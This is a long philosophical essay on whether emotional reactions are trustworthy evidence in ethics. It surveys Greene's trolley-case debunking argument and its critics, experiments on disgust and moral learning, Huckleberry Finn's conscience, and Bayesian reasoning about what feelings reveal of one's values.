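5. The judgement that it is better to save five people than one comes from weighing costs and benefits, which is not open to the same objection.
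6. So when the two judgements conflict, we should give more weight to the one that favours saving the five.

Greene and his colleagues tested the claim about emotion by scanning people's brains while they considered some forty moral dilemmas. Dilemmas that involved personal violence produced more activity in areas linked to emotion, including the amygdala. Impersonal dilemmas produced more activity in areas linked to reasoning and working memory. In one difficult dilemma, villagers are hiding from soldiers who will kill them all if they hear a baby crying, and the only way to keep the baby quiet is to smother it. When people approved of harm in cases like this, the reasoning areas were more active than when they disapproved. Other researchers found that patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain important for emotion, approved of personal violence more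 often than healthy people did.

Singer and Greene explain the emotional response by evolution. Our ancestors lived in small groups and could only hurt one another at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling. Singer asks why it should matter morally whether someone kills by a method that was possible a million years ago or by a newer one with the same result.

Greene adds that deontological theories are rationalisations. He imagines a friend, Alice, who praises some of her dates for their wit and complains that others are self-absorbed. But she has liked everyone above six foot four and nobody below it. You can conclude that she is rationalising without examining what she says about wit. Similarly, Greene finds it suspicious that complicated theories of rights happen to forbid what sets off people's emotional alarms.

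This argument mainly targets Kant, so it is an odd one for a rationalist to borrow. Greene is inclined to agree with Hume that all moral judgement has some emotional component. He thinks people who weigh costs and benefits also feel something, but that their feelings work more like a currency than an alarm. Singer, who is closer to traditional rationalism, hopes to separate the moral judgements we owe to evolution and culture from those that have a rational basis.

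### Do the brain scans matter?

Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, argues that the brain scans contribute nothing to this argument. Showing that a judgement is emotional doesn't show that it is unreliable, since sentimentalists think emotions are a way of finding out what is right. Calling emotions rough shortcuts doesn't help either, because we would already have to know the right answers in ethics to know that a shortcut leads to wrong ones. Evolution presumably also shaped our ability to weigh harms and benefits, so an evolutionary origin is not a reason to distrust emotions alone.

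The remaining claim is that something morally irrelevant triggers people's emotional reactions. Berker points out that the argument would be just as good without the word "emotional". To assess it, we need to know what people respond to and whether it matters morally, and we cannot learn the latter from a brain scan.

Berker also doubts that people are responding to close-up violence. Frances Kamm imagined five people sitting on a giant revolving tray in the path of a trolley. You can swing them to safety only by pushing the tray, which will hit and kill a bystander. Kamm thinks it is permissible to push, although this is as close-up and physical as shoving a man off a bridge. Even if deontological intuitions respond to something irrelevant, Berker thinks deontologists can make a similar complaint about weighing harms and benefits, for example that it ignores the separateness of persons.

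Greene replies with an analogy to research showing that a defendant's race affects jury decisions in death-penalty cases. To conclude that some of those decisions are unfair, we also need the premise that race ought to make no difference, which the research does not supply. But nobody would say that the research contributed nothing to the conclusion. In the same way, he thinks experiments can show what people respond to, even if we must decide for ourselves whether it should matter.

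He supports this with an experiment that varied how the stranger falls from the footbridge. Separate groups of people judged whether each action was morally acceptable.

| What you do | People who find it acceptable |
|---|---|
| Push him with your hands | 31% |
| Push him with a pole | 33% |
| Open a trapdoor with a switch next to him | 59% |
| Open a trapdoor with a switch further away | 63% |

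It took an experiment to show that people's judgments about the footbridge case depend little on distance or touch but heavily on whether the killer uses muscle power. Hardly anyone, whatever their moral theory, would say that killing a man with a pole is worse than killing him with a switch, so Greene seems right that the effect of muscle power counts against people's intuitions about the case.

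But muscle power explains only part of the disapproval. When a distant switch replaces the push, the share of people who object falls from 69 per cent to 37 per cent, so something else must explain the remaining objections. Greene accepts that people are also sensitive to whether the agent uses the victim as a means, which many philosophers think is morally relevant. Someone's horror at the footbridge case is therefore partly a response to muscle power and partly a response to something that may be a good reason not to kill the man. Even if the debunking argument succeeds completely, her horror is still good evidence that she minds hurting people with her own hands.

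Berker's point about deleting the word "emotional" also still holds after Greene's reply. A reaction is unreliable if it responds to the wrong thing. A calm judgement that depended on muscle power would be just as unreliable as an emotional one, while indignation could be reliable if it consistently picked out betrayals. Greene agrees that brain scans are not essential to his case. He uses them as one of several kinds of support for his theory that two different mental processes produce moral judgements. He needs that theory to show that judgements in favour of saving the five avoid the same objection.

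### Does careful thought favour consequentialism?

The evidence for that part of the theory has weakened. Greene's team originally reported that people took 6.8 seconds on average to approve of personal violence and 5.0 seconds to reject it, as if those who approved first had to overcome an emotion. Berker noticed that some of the dilemmas had an obvious answer. In one, an architect considers pushing his unpleasant boss off a building, and almost everyone quickly says no. Without such cases, the difference in time was not reliable. Greene concedes that these times do not support his theory, although he denies that his statistical test was invalid. He relies instead on a later experiment in which a distracting task slowed only consequentialist judgements, though it did not make them less common.

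Guy Kahane argues that the trolley studies conflate two contrasts. Approving of pushing the stranger is both consequentialist and counterintuitive. To tell which matters, researchers need cases where the deontological answer is the counterintuitive one. A famous example is Kant's claim that it would be wrong to lie to a murderer about where your friend is hiding. Most people find it obvious that you should lie, so they would have to override their intuition to agree with Kant. Kahane and his colleagues scanned people considering dilemmas of both kinds. They found that brain activity differed mostly between intuitive and counterintuitive judgements, whichever moral theory the judgements fitted. Greene mentions Kant's example but treats it as an exception.

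If careful thought leads to consequentialist judgements, people should make more of them when they have time to think and fewer when they are distracted or tired. A 2024 meta-analysis combined 68 studies that tested this prediction, with 14,003 participants. In these studies, researchers gave people something to memorise, tired them out, hurried or delayed their answers, or encouraged them to think carefully. On average, thinking more increased consequentialist judgements by 0.06 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.12, which narrowly missed statistical significance. One standard correction for unpublished studies reduced the estimate to -0.02. In studies that used only dilemmas about personal violence, where Greene's theory most clearly predicts an effect, the increase was 0.03. Greene could reply that these methods are bad at changing how much people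 think, but most of the studies that checked reported that their method had worked.

Gawronski and Ng (2024) argue in *Beyond Trolleyology* that trolley cases are the wrong tool for the question. Someone who approves of pushing a stranger to his death to save five people may care a lot about the five, or may not mind killing. People with strong psychopathic traits approve more often than others, and it would be surprising if they cared more about the greater good. Someone who disapproves may be following a rule against killing, or may prefer not to act.

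Gawronski and Ng separate these possibilities with the CNI model, named after consequences, norms and inaction. Participants consider each dilemma in four versions. In one set, a hospital director can stop a virus from spreading by giving a student a drug that will kill her. The virus is deadly to children and old people in one version and only causes stomach cramps in another. In the other two versions, the student will die unless the director takes her out of quarantine, which risks spreading the virus. Participants who care about consequences will change their answers depending on how dangerous the virus is. Those who care about norms will refuse to kill the student and will also act to save her. Those who prefer inaction will tend to do nothing in all four versions.

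Across the studies that used this model, people who reflected more were slightly more sensitive to both consequences (a correlation of 0.08) and norms (0.12). In three experiments, asking people to think about reasons for their choices made them more sensitive to norms but had no reliable effect on their sensitivity to consequences. If these results are right, Singer and Greene cannot assume that careful thought supports only their side. Greene gets some support from a Polish sample of 702 people, in which concern for consequences predicted answers to the switch case better than answers to the footbridge case, while concern for norms predicted answers to the footbridge case better. The two cases do seem to draw on different concerns, but that does not make one concern more rational than the other.

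Greene has since changed his argument. According to Lott, he says that automatic responses are trustworthy only where evolution, culture or personal experience has had a chance to shape them by trial and error, so we should rely on them less when a problem is new. On this view, the case against an emotion depends on how people came to have it, and emotions about familiar problems may still be trustworthy.

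### Dirty desks and bitter drinks

Singer and Greene are concerned with integral emotions. Incidental emotions would give a simpler reason to distrust emotional reactions if they could easily change people's moral judgements. Several experiments in the 2000s seemed to show that they could.

Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust when they read a particular word, either "take" or "often", and to forget the instruction. The participants then read short stories, including one about second cousins who have a sexual relationship. They judged the couple more harshly if the story contained their word. In another story, a student council representative merely chose topics of broad interest for discussion. Many participants whose word appeared in it judged this at least somewhat wrong, and one explained, "It just seems like he's up to something."

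Simone Schnall, Haidt and Gerald Clore seated some people at a stained, sticky desk near an overflowing bin. This made people more likely to condemn acts such as eating a dead pet dog, but only if they were highly sensitive to their own bodily states. In another well-known experiment, 57 students each drank something bitter, something sweet or water, and those who had the bitter drink made harsher moral judgements.

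Later studies have not supported these findings. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin collected 50 published and unpublished studies in which researchers had made people feel incidental disgust. On average, disgust made judgements harsher by 0.11 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen disgusted person would be harsher than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. After a correction for publication bias, the estimate was -0.01. Eleven groups of researchers then repeated the bitter-drink experiment with 1,137 participants and found no reliable effect on moral judgement.

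Researchers have also tested feelings other than disgust. People who had just watched a funny clip from *Saturday Night Live* were more willing to approve of pushing the stranger than people who had watched a dull documentary. In six later experiments with 727 American students, analyzed with the CNI model, a happy mood reduced sensitivity to moral norms, but sadness and anger had no significant effect. The effect of cheerfulness may therefore be real, although far fewer studies have tested it than have tested disgust.

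### Two ways to read the weak effects

These results should reassure anyone who wants to rely on moral judgements. Incidental emotions can carry over into people's judgements, but a nasty smell seems to make little or no difference to what people think is wrong. An observer who notices that the drains smell therefore has less reason to distrust a listener's opinion of the neighbour than to distrust her wince, which may be a reaction to the smell.

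The philosopher Joshua May uses the same results against sentimentalists. If emotion drives moral judgement, he argues, making people feel disgusted should noticeably change their judgements. At most, disgust makes their judgements slightly harsher, usually about things they would have condemned anyway. May concludes that moral judgement depends mainly on reasoning about things like harm and intention, although much of this reasoning is quick and unconscious.

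He also thinks the results create a dilemma for people who want to debunk large parts of morality, because they need to find an influence on moral judgement that is both irrelevant and strong. Disgust at a dirty desk is clearly irrelevant but has a weak influence, whereas whether someone is used as a means or harmed as a side effect has a stronger influence but may well be relevant. This describes most of the evidence well, but Greene's trapdoor experiment is an exception. The use of muscle power looks irrelevant, yet it changed the answers of about a quarter to a third of the participants.

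Sentimentalists can reply that they never thought smells and bitter drinks were a source of moral judgement. Hume and Smith wanted people to set aside passing moods before judging anyone. Epistemic sentimentalists are interested in integral emotions, such as anger at the neighbour for what he did to J., because only an emotion about an act can fit or fail to fit it. They would expect unrelated feelings to have little effect, at least on people who can tell them apart from integral emotions. If the effects had been large, sentimentalists would have had to explain why anyone should trust such an unstable source of knowledge.

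Integral emotions are closely associated with moral judgements. In studies Greene describes, people read about companies that had harmed someone, and the average outrage at each case correlated almost perfectly (0.98) with the average punishment people wanted. In another study, Haidt and two colleagues asked about acts such as cleaning a bathroom with an old national flag. Whether people said that seeing the act would bother them predicted their condemnation better than whether they thought it hurt anyone. Gawronski and Ng report that sensitivity to moral norms is higher in people who feel more concern for others and much lower in people with strong psychopathic traits (a correlation of -0.45).

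May can accept all of this and say that people are outraged because they have already judged that the company did wrong. To find out whether the outrage or the judgment comes first, an experiment would have to change how people feel about an act without changing what they believe about it. The disgust experiments tried to do this, but the feelings they induced were not about the act.

Brain damage comes closer to isolating the effect of emotion, since it can reduce a person's emotional responses while leaving much of their reasoning intact. Patients with such damage approved of personal violence more often, which seems to support the sentimentalists, but some researchers object that the damage also reached areas involved in reasoning. Berker notes that many patients with this kind of damage make decisions in their own lives that are disastrous by almost any standard, which is a problem for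 anyone who cites them and then advises people to discount their emotions.

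## Do emotional reactions reflect good learning?

An experienced chess player can see at once that a move is good, often without considering the bad moves that tempt weaker players. People trust her judgement even though it is quick. The philosopher Peter Railton thinks moral feelings can be similar. In *The affective dog and its rational tale*, Railton (2014) draws on neuroscience to argue that affect is a flexible learning system, which keeps revising a person's sense of what is good and bad in their surroundings, rather than a set of push-button responses. If he is right, a feeling may reflect far more experience than the person could put into words.

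### Railton's lawyer and the two siblings

Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, retells Railton's main example before replying to it. A lawyer defending a client accused of murder has very strong evidence, but she has a growing feeling that she is losing the jury, who find her careful, detached style cold and condescending. She drops that style, looks each juror in the eye, speaks from the heart and wins. Her feeling came from long experience of other people and was not innate or a reflex. She only dimly understood it at first, and she thought about it before acting on it.

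Railton also defends most people's reaction to a well-known story about incest. Haidt (2012), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, describes Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on holiday from college, who decide to have sex because it might be interesting and fun. They use several forms of birth control, do it only once, and everything turns out well. Most people condemn them, and continue to do so even when they struggle to give a coherent reason, which Haidt calls "moral dumbfounding". Railton thinks these people may have noticed, without being able to express it, that the siblings took a reckless gamble with their relationship. He compares it to Russian roulette, which is foolish to play even if you survive.

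This defends the verdict well, but it doesn't show that people reach it by sensing the risk. The psychologist Cushman (2013) cites research suggesting that people condemn incest between others partly because they are averse to committing it themselves. If a listener would feel just as disgusted had the siblings risked nothing, her disgust isn't evidence that they were reckless, even if she is right that they were.

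### Two ways to learn what an action is worth

How far a feeling can be trusted depends partly on the kind of learning behind it. In model-based learning, a person or animal learns what leads to what and works out an action's value from its expected consequences, which is roughly what people call reasoning or planning. In model-free learning, the learner stores a value for each action in each situation, based on past rewards, without predicting the action's consequences. Model-free learning takes much less effort because the learner only has to pick the action with the highest stored value.

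An experiment with rats shows the difference. Researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever for food. They then take it away, feed it until it has no more interest in food, and put it back. A simple model-free rule for updating the value of pressing, V, after each press is:

new V = V + 0.2(r − V)

Here r is the reward from the latest press, and r − V is the prediction error, or how much better the press turned out than expected. The learning rate, 0.2, is invented. Suppose V starts at 0 and food is worth 1 to a hungry rat. The first press raises V to 0.2, the second to 0.36, and after ten presses it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89.

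Once the rat is full, food is worth 0 to it, but V stays at 0.89 until the rat presses the lever again. Each press then reduces V by a fifth. A model-based learner predicts that pressing the lever will produce food, which is now worth 0, so it values pressing at 0 straight away.

| Presses since the rat ate its fill | Model-free value of pressing | Model-based value of pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.893 | 0 |
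| 1 | 0.714 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.292 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.120 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.096 | 0 |

The model-free value takes ten presses to fall below 0.1. Whether real rats go back to pressing the lever depends on the conditions, which suggests that they learn in both ways. One condition is how much training they have had. Greene describes rats whose food had begun to make them ill. Those with little training soon stopped eating it, but those with a strong habit could need several bouts of nausea before they stopped.

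If a rat that has eaten its fill still has an urge to press the lever, that is good evidence that pressing used to bring something it wanted, but no evidence that it wants food now.

### How hitting comes to feel bad

Cushman (2013) and Crockett (2013, *Models of morality*) independently applied this distinction to moral judgement. A child who hits another child sees him cry and gets into trouble. After this happens enough times, hitting feels bad even when the child isn't thinking about the consequences. People can acquire similar aversions to things they have never done, such as shooting someone, by watching others, listening to warnings or imagining the results.

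Cushman and his colleagues tested this by asking people to perform pretend acts of violence. For example, participants hit an experimenter's "leg" with a hammer, knowing it was a plastic pipe inside his trousers, or fired a heavy replica gun at his face. Their blood vessels constricted, which is a sign of aversion. This happened more when they performed the acts than when they watched someone else perform them or made similar movements that looked harmless. Nobody expected harm, and watching should have brought harm to mind just as much as doing, so participants seem to have been reacting to the action itself.

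In later studies, people rated how upset they would be by violent actions that caused no harm, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, and by harm that involved no violent action, such as seeing a football player break his leg. People who expected to be more upset by the actions were more likely to reject killing one person to save several, even when they answered the two sets of questions two years apart. How upset they expected to be by the harm predicted their answers about killing one to save several weakly or not at all.

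This gives a new explanation of why people object to pushing the stranger off the footbridge but not to turning the trolley with a switch. Pushing people has usually turned out badly, so that action has a negative stored value, while hitting a switch does not. Model-based learning favours saving the five in both cases if the person cares about each life equally. Cushman prefers this account to a contrast between emotion and reason, because someone has to care about lives before the number of lives can affect their choice.

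Both psychologists also try to explain why people think it is worse to use someone's death as a means than to cause it as a side effect. Cushman suggests that using a death as a means requires making "harm this person" a step in a plan, and that people have learned that such plans tend to end badly. Crockett suggests that people reflexively stop thinking ahead when they come to something horrible. They can ignore a death that is a side effect and still count the five survivors, but if the five survive only because of the death, they stop thinking before they get to the survivors.

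If either explanation is right, people could make this distinction without grasping any moral principle. That weakens the argument that the principle must be true because so many people respond as if it were, though it doesn't show that the principle is false.

Crockett mentions one way thinking can change a habit of feeling. A person who imagines the consequences of an action may retrain its stored value without performing it. In the lever example, this would be like the rat imagining the ten disappointing presses instead of making them.

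### Good data and good training

Greene accepts much of what Railton says about learning. He now thinks people mostly learn their horror at pushing the stranger, but he doesn't think this makes the horror trustworthy. To acquire a good intuition, a person needs good data and a good trainer. Good data is a representative set of cases. A good trainer, which need not be a person, gives feedback that matches the values of whoever will rely on the intuition.

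He gives the example of learning to fish. Someone who learned in the Caribbean may do well in the Mediterranean but not on a frozen lake in Manitoba, because fishing there is too different. A learner also needs an instructor who knows which fish are worth catching, which depends on the aim, such as catching tasty fish or fishing sustainably.

A rat in a maze can go wrong in the same ways. If someone moves the cheese, the rat's habits lead it to the wrong place. If its favourite food contains a slow poison it cannot taste, each meal rewards the rat while bringing it closer to death. Planning will not save the rat unless it learns the poison is there. Bad training is therefore a problem for reasoning as well as for habit, although Greene thinks a creature that can reason is easier to correct.

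Railton's examples are about feelings that change with experience, whereas Greene is concerned with what a feeling does at the moment of decision. A response can be inflexible at that moment even if it was learned flexibly. For example, a person may have learned her horror of violence from thousands of varied experiences. When she considers the footbridge case, she can overrule the horror, but she can't turn it off just because the facts are unusual.

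Railton (2017) argues in *Moral Learning* that people's intuitions depend on models of the world as well as on habits. He points out that when rats rest after exploring a maze, their brain activity traces out routes through it, including shortcuts they have never taken. He also describes experiments in which babies watched a puppet struggle up a hill while another helped or hindered it. Babies preferred the helper, but by eight months they also preferred a puppet that hindered a hinderer to one that helped it, which a simple dislike of hindering would not explain.

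Greene allows that some moral intuitions may come from unconscious models, but he thinks they would still be inflexible, like intuitions about grammar. If the rules of English changed overnight, the newly correct sentences would still sound wrong, however well people understood the change. Greene seems right that such feelings are inflexible in the moment, but Railton's evidence suggests that people's feelings may respond to more of the circumstances than Greene's comparison with a lever-pressing rat implies.

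### Strange cases

Greene thinks philosophers rely on bad data when they test moral theories against imaginary cases. In the footbridge case, people have to suppose that violence against an innocent person has the best possible result, and then say how they feel about it. But their feelings formed in a world where such violence almost always has terrible results.

Greene makes the same complaint about John Rawls's objection that utilitarianism, which tells people to maximise happiness, could justify slavery. Slavery would maximise happiness only if a typical owner gained more from having a slave than the slave lost. He asks whether anyone would agree to be a slave for half their life in order to own one for the other half. If nobody would, then a world in which slavery maximises happiness is so unlike ours that we should not trust our feelings about it.

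To make fun of his opponents, Greene imagines three philosophical rats, representing Kant, Aristotle and the utilitarian John Stuart Mill. All three feel they must press the lever although they no longer want food. The Kant rat calls pressing a duty, and the Aristotle rat thinks it shows good character. The Mill rat notices that pressing does nobody any good and stops, though she feels a little uncomfortable.

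But pressing is pointless for the full rat because food was the only reason to press, whereas deontologists deny that good consequences are the only reason to refrain from violence. They can also question whether the data are bad, because that depends on which features of a case matter. The footbridge case is very unlike ordinary violence if only consequences matter, but it is like ordinary violence in the relevant respect if attacking a person who is threatening nobody matters in itself. Greene's diagnosis will therefore mainly convince people who already think that moral feelings ought to track consequences.

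Greene also argues that people arrive at consequentialism when they apply model-based thinking to the first principles of morality. This seems hasty because, as Cushman notes, a model-based learner could care more about obeying the law or about its reputation than about saving lives. Model-based thinking can help a learner get what it values, but it does not determine those values. People also make mistakes when they calculate. *The Decision Process Scale (DPS)* points out that nobody can predict every consequence of an action, so weighing costs and benefits does not guarantee the best result. Greene accepts this and thinks it is usually best to rely on good moral habits.

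### Disputes between groups

Greene divides moral problems into "Me vs. Us" and "Us vs. Them". "Me vs. Us" problems are about whether individuals will cooperate with the people around them, for instance by keeping promises and not stealing. He thinks intuitions handle these fairly well, because people get plenty of practice and soon find out how others react to what they do. He thinks intuitions do much worse with "Us vs. Them" problems, which are conflicts between groups with different interests or values.

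Bad training can make emotional reactions wrong, even though the learning process itself may work perfectly well. People who disagree about abortion or capital punishment often have opposite gut feelings, which can't both be right. Each person has learned from the approval and disapproval of their own group, which teaches them how to get on with their neighbours. Greene suggests that even views about climate change can form this way, as people find out which opinion is welcome where they live.

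He makes this point by changing the story of the lawyer, whose client belongs to a disadvantaged minority. In the new version, the prosecutor is even better than she is at sensing what will move a jury, and he subtly appeals to the jurors' prejudices until they convict her client, an innocent man. The prosecutor's feelings about the jurors are as accurate as hers were. In both versions, a good feel for people wins the case, and whether the verdict is just depends on which side has it.

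Feelings can also improve. Railton thinks many Americans came to accept same-sex marriage largely because they felt empathy for relatives, friends and colleagues who had come out as gay. Greene agrees, but thinks the case may be unusual because gay people are born into all kinds of families, including ones hostile to gay people, whereas white parents with strong racial prejudices will not discover that their child is black. In his terms, parents who found out that their son was gay got new data about gay people from someone whose happiness they already cared about.

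### What Railton and Greene agree on

Greene says that he and Railton don't fundamentally disagree about how feelings are learned or how they go wrong. Railton wrote in 2014 that statistical learning and empathy "are not magic". He thinks they give people some reason to hold a belief, though other evidence can defeat it, and that they will mislead anyone whose experience was poor, unrepresentative or biased. He lists racism among their failures.

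They differ in emphasis, partly because Greene thinks the main purpose of moral philosophy is to settle disagreements. Someone who uses it that way will mostly deal with cases where intuitions conflict, and so will have more reason to worry about intuitions than someone who wants to know how to treat a friend.

*Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* argues that, even if sophisticated learning produces our moral intuitions, philosophers who appeal to them should give reasons to think they are trustworthy. This seems right, but philosophers who dismiss these intuitions should give reasons too, because knowing that people learned a feeling doesn't show whether it is reliable.

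### Later experiments on moral learning

*Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* (Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues, 2020) found that people relied more on model-free learning when trying to avoid harming someone else than when trying to avoid harming themselves. *Deciding for others diminishes model-based decision-making but depends on individual prosociality* reports a similar shift away from planning when people decide for someone else. If this is also true outside the laboratory, people may be especially slow to update their sense of what hurts others when circumstances change.

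In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) gave 2,328 participants a series of realistic dilemmas in which a moral rule favoured one option and weighing costs and benefits favoured the other. Participants saw the consequences of each decision before they made the next. Over 13 choices, they shifted towards whichever approach was producing better results. Many seemed to be learning how far to trust each approach in general.

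The experiments support Railton's view that moral decision-making responds to experience, and they show that it can do so quickly. They also support Greene's warning, because two people who learn equally well can end up trusting opposite approaches if their early choices happen to turn out differently. But the experiments measured people's choices, so they do not show that people's feelings changed as quickly.

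### A test for any reaction

Greene's conditions suggest asking whether a person formed an emotional reaction through experience with cases like the current one, and whether the feedback that shaped it reflected what matters in the current case.

The listener's anger at J.'s neighbour draws on both long experience and relevant feedback. She has been doing and receiving favours since childhood, and she has seen what happens to friendships in which one person does all the taking. When she took too much herself, people complained or stopped helping, so the feedback depended largely on whether she was treating them fairly. Her anger is therefore reasonable evidence that someone who behaves as J. describes is a bad friend.

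Someone who thinks favours should be done with no expectation of return will say that her friends trained her badly. The test cannot settle that dispute, because answering the second question requires some view of what matters. A reaction that passes is a good guide for people who share the values behind the feedback, but passing does not show that those values are correct.

Suppose a manager feels distrust whenever a job applicant avoids eye contact. He has interviewed hundreds of people and thinks he is a good judge of character. But he has turned down almost everyone he distrusted, so he has never found out how many of them were honest. His only feedback came from colleagues who shared his impression. His distrust fails the test, however many interviews he has done. To find out whether it is reliable, he would have to hire some of the people he distrusts and see whether they are honest.

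## Do a person's reactions reveal what that person values?

The manager's distrust of applicants who avoid eye contact can be good evidence that he cares about honesty, or at least about having people look at him, even though he may be wrong about every applicant. Feelings are harder to interpret when they conflict with what someone sincerely claims to value. Philosophers often discuss this problem using the hero of Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* as an example.

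### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

Huck, a white boy from Missouri, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. As they approach the place where Jim will be legally free, Huck's conscience starts to trouble him. The only principles he knows treat slaves as property, so he believes he is helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never did him any harm. He decides to report Jim and immediately feels "light as a feather". But as he paddles towards the shore, Jim calls out that Huck is the best friend he has ever had, and Huck feels sick. Two men looking for runaways ask Huck whether the man on the raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell the truth, can't, and says the man is white. Afterwards he thinks he did wrong because he was too weak to do right.

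Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, points out that all of Huck's reasons favour handing Jim over, and that the only thing against it is sympathy, by which Bennett means any kind of fellow-feeling. Jim's words take away Huck's will to turn him in, without giving Huck an argument about friendship or making him doubt that people can be property. Twain described the episode as a collision between "a sound heart" and "a deformed conscience".

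The philosopher Nomy Arpaly thinks Huck's reaction is more than an unreasoned feeling. On the raft he has come to see Jim as a person much like himself, although he never puts it that way. She argues that he therefore helps Jim for a good moral reason without knowing that it is one. James Montmarquet denies that Huck deserves any praise, because Huck does not believe he ought to help Jim. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) defends Bennett's view against Montmarquet's.

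Someone who wants to know what Huck values will care more about how far his concern extends than about whether he deserves praise. If he feels for Jim only as a friend, he might hand over a runaway he had never met, but if he is responding to Jim's humanity, he would probably hesitate to hand over a stranger too. His sickness in the canoe is about equally likely in both cases, so an observer would have to see how he treats someone other than Jim.

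Not all of Huck's feelings favour Jim. His guilt about Miss Watson and his relief at deciding to report Jim are evidence that he cares about doing what he thinks is right. He feels bad after protecting Jim, but he works out that he would have felt just as bad if he had given him up, so an observer who measured only how bad he felt could not tell which choice he had made.

Bennett also discusses the conscience of Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps. Himmler told SS generals that they had to carry out mass murder and still remain "decent fellows". He suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his doctor attributed to an inner conflict. A sensible reading is that his nausea was some evidence of sympathy, but the years he spent organising murder were much stronger evidence of how little that sympathy counted with him. If people's involuntary reactions showed what they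 really valued, Himmler would have valued the lives of his victims.

Bennett thinks people should check their principles against their sympathies, as the poet Wilfred Owen did when the First World War turned him from an enthusiastic soldier into a near-pacifist. But he refuses to give feelings "a blank cheque". A mother, for example, may have to hand her screaming child to a doctor, however much she wants to hold on to him. Hume also wanted people to correct their first sympathies.

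### When feelings and words disagree

The philosopher Jesse Prinz thinks a person's lasting moral values are dispositions to feel certain emotions, such as anger or disgust at others for doing something and guilt or shame for doing it oneself. On this view, someone who never feels these emotions does not hold the value, even if he says he does.

Prinz tested whether ordinary people treat emotions this way by asking a small class of undergraduates about Fred, whose fraternity brothers smoke marijuana. Fred insists that this is morally acceptable, but seeing them do it disgusts him. He smokes some himself to prove his point and then feels deeply ashamed. Of the students, 68.4 per cent thought that Fred really believed smoking marijuana was wrong. The rest thought he felt bad about something he believed to be acceptable.

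Another group of about twenty people read about Frank, who says that smoking marijuana is wrong but feels no anger or disgust when his fraternity brothers do it. One day, when they are out, he smokes some and feels no shame. This time 89.5 per cent thought that he really found it acceptable.

The answers about Frank are harder to interpret because he also smokes in secret, so participants may have judged him a hypocrite for what he did rather than what he felt. Fred's case is a cleaner test because only his feelings, not his behaviour, contradict his words, and nearly a third of the class believed his words. Prinz acknowledges that people may distrust what others say about themselves, and that people's ideas about moral judgement could be wrong. If Fred grew up in a strict household and has since changed his mind, he might keep feeling ashamed for years, much as the trained rat keeps pressing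 the lever after it has stopped wanting food.

### Learning about one's own values

Fred might also wonder what his shame shows about him. People often discover that they were mistaken about what they wanted. They look forward to something and then find it disappointing, or they realise that they pursued a career because everyone around them expected it. Wentworth and Lorell (2024) argue in *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* that the evidence for such discoveries comes from reward, meaning the brain's own good and bad signals, since people cannot learn what to want from facts about the outside world. They think people use these signals like any other evidence to learn about their values, but that the signals are not themselves the values.

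Their example is a dish called escamoles. A man eats some for the first time and enjoys it, so he concludes that he values it. Then someone tells him that escamoles are ant larvae. He imagines them squirming in his mouth, feels disgusted, and lowers his estimate of how much he values the dish. Someone else tells him that they are very healthy. He already knows that he values health, so he raises his estimate again without feeling anything. Finally, he reflects that he would feel disgusted at putting any insect in his mouth, regardless of his values. This explains away part of his disgust, so he reverses some of the reduction it caused.

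Some invented numbers show how much difference the last step can make. Suppose that before he feels disgusted, he thinks there is a probability of 0.3 that eating the dish conflicts with his values. He thinks he would feel disgust with probability 0.9 if it does and 0.2 if it does not. Once he feels disgusted, Bayes' rule gives:

P(conflict, given disgust) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 0.66

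Now he learns that he has a built-in aversion to eating insects. With such an aversion, he would very probably feel disgust in either case, so the two probabilities rise to 0.95 and 0.8:

P(conflict, given disgust and the aversion) = (0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.285 / 0.845 ≈ 0.34

| What he knows | Disgust if the dish conflicts with his values | Disgust if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Probability of conflict |
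|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that he feels disgusted | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 0.66 |
| That he also has a built-in aversion | 0.95 | 0.8 | about 1.2 | 0.34 |

The two rows are consistent. If he had first thought there was a one in four chance that he had such an aversion, and that nothing else could disgust him about a dish he had no objection to, the probability of disgust without a conflict would be 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.2. His disgust feels the same in both rows, but once he knows about the aversion, it raises his estimate only from 0.3 to 0.34, so he learns almost nothing from it about his values.

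In the discussion of Wentworth and Lorell's essay, a reader named Johannes described a sadist who feels good whenever he hurts someone but does not endorse hurting people and avoids it. The reply was that this man can reason like the eater. If he is sure that his brain automatically produces pleasure at other people's pain, the pleasure is weaker evidence that he values their pain.

This works only if he can tell which of his feelings are automatic responses and which reflect his values. Another reader asked how anyone knows that built-in reactions are not values. Parents' delight in their children presumably has a built-in cause too, but few parents would conclude that it is poor evidence that they value their children. A biological cause explains a feeling away only if it would produce the feeling whatever the person valued, and the person cannot tell from the feeling alone whether it would.

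### Finding out or changing?

Another objection is that people who try something and dislike it have learned about the thing, not about themselves. One reader pointed out that a teenager who gives up an ideal has usually changed his values rather than discovered what they always were. He compared this change to wine maturing in a barrel.

Wentworth and Lorell responded with a second essay, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*. They imagine a television showing a strange computer-generated object. No such object exists, but viewers can notice a scratch on it and predict that the scratch will still be there a minute later. They can do this because the pictures are much easier to summarise as views of one object than as unrelated patches of light. Wentworth and Lorell think a person's values are real in the same sense, as whatever consistent set of valuations best summarises the person's reward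 signals.

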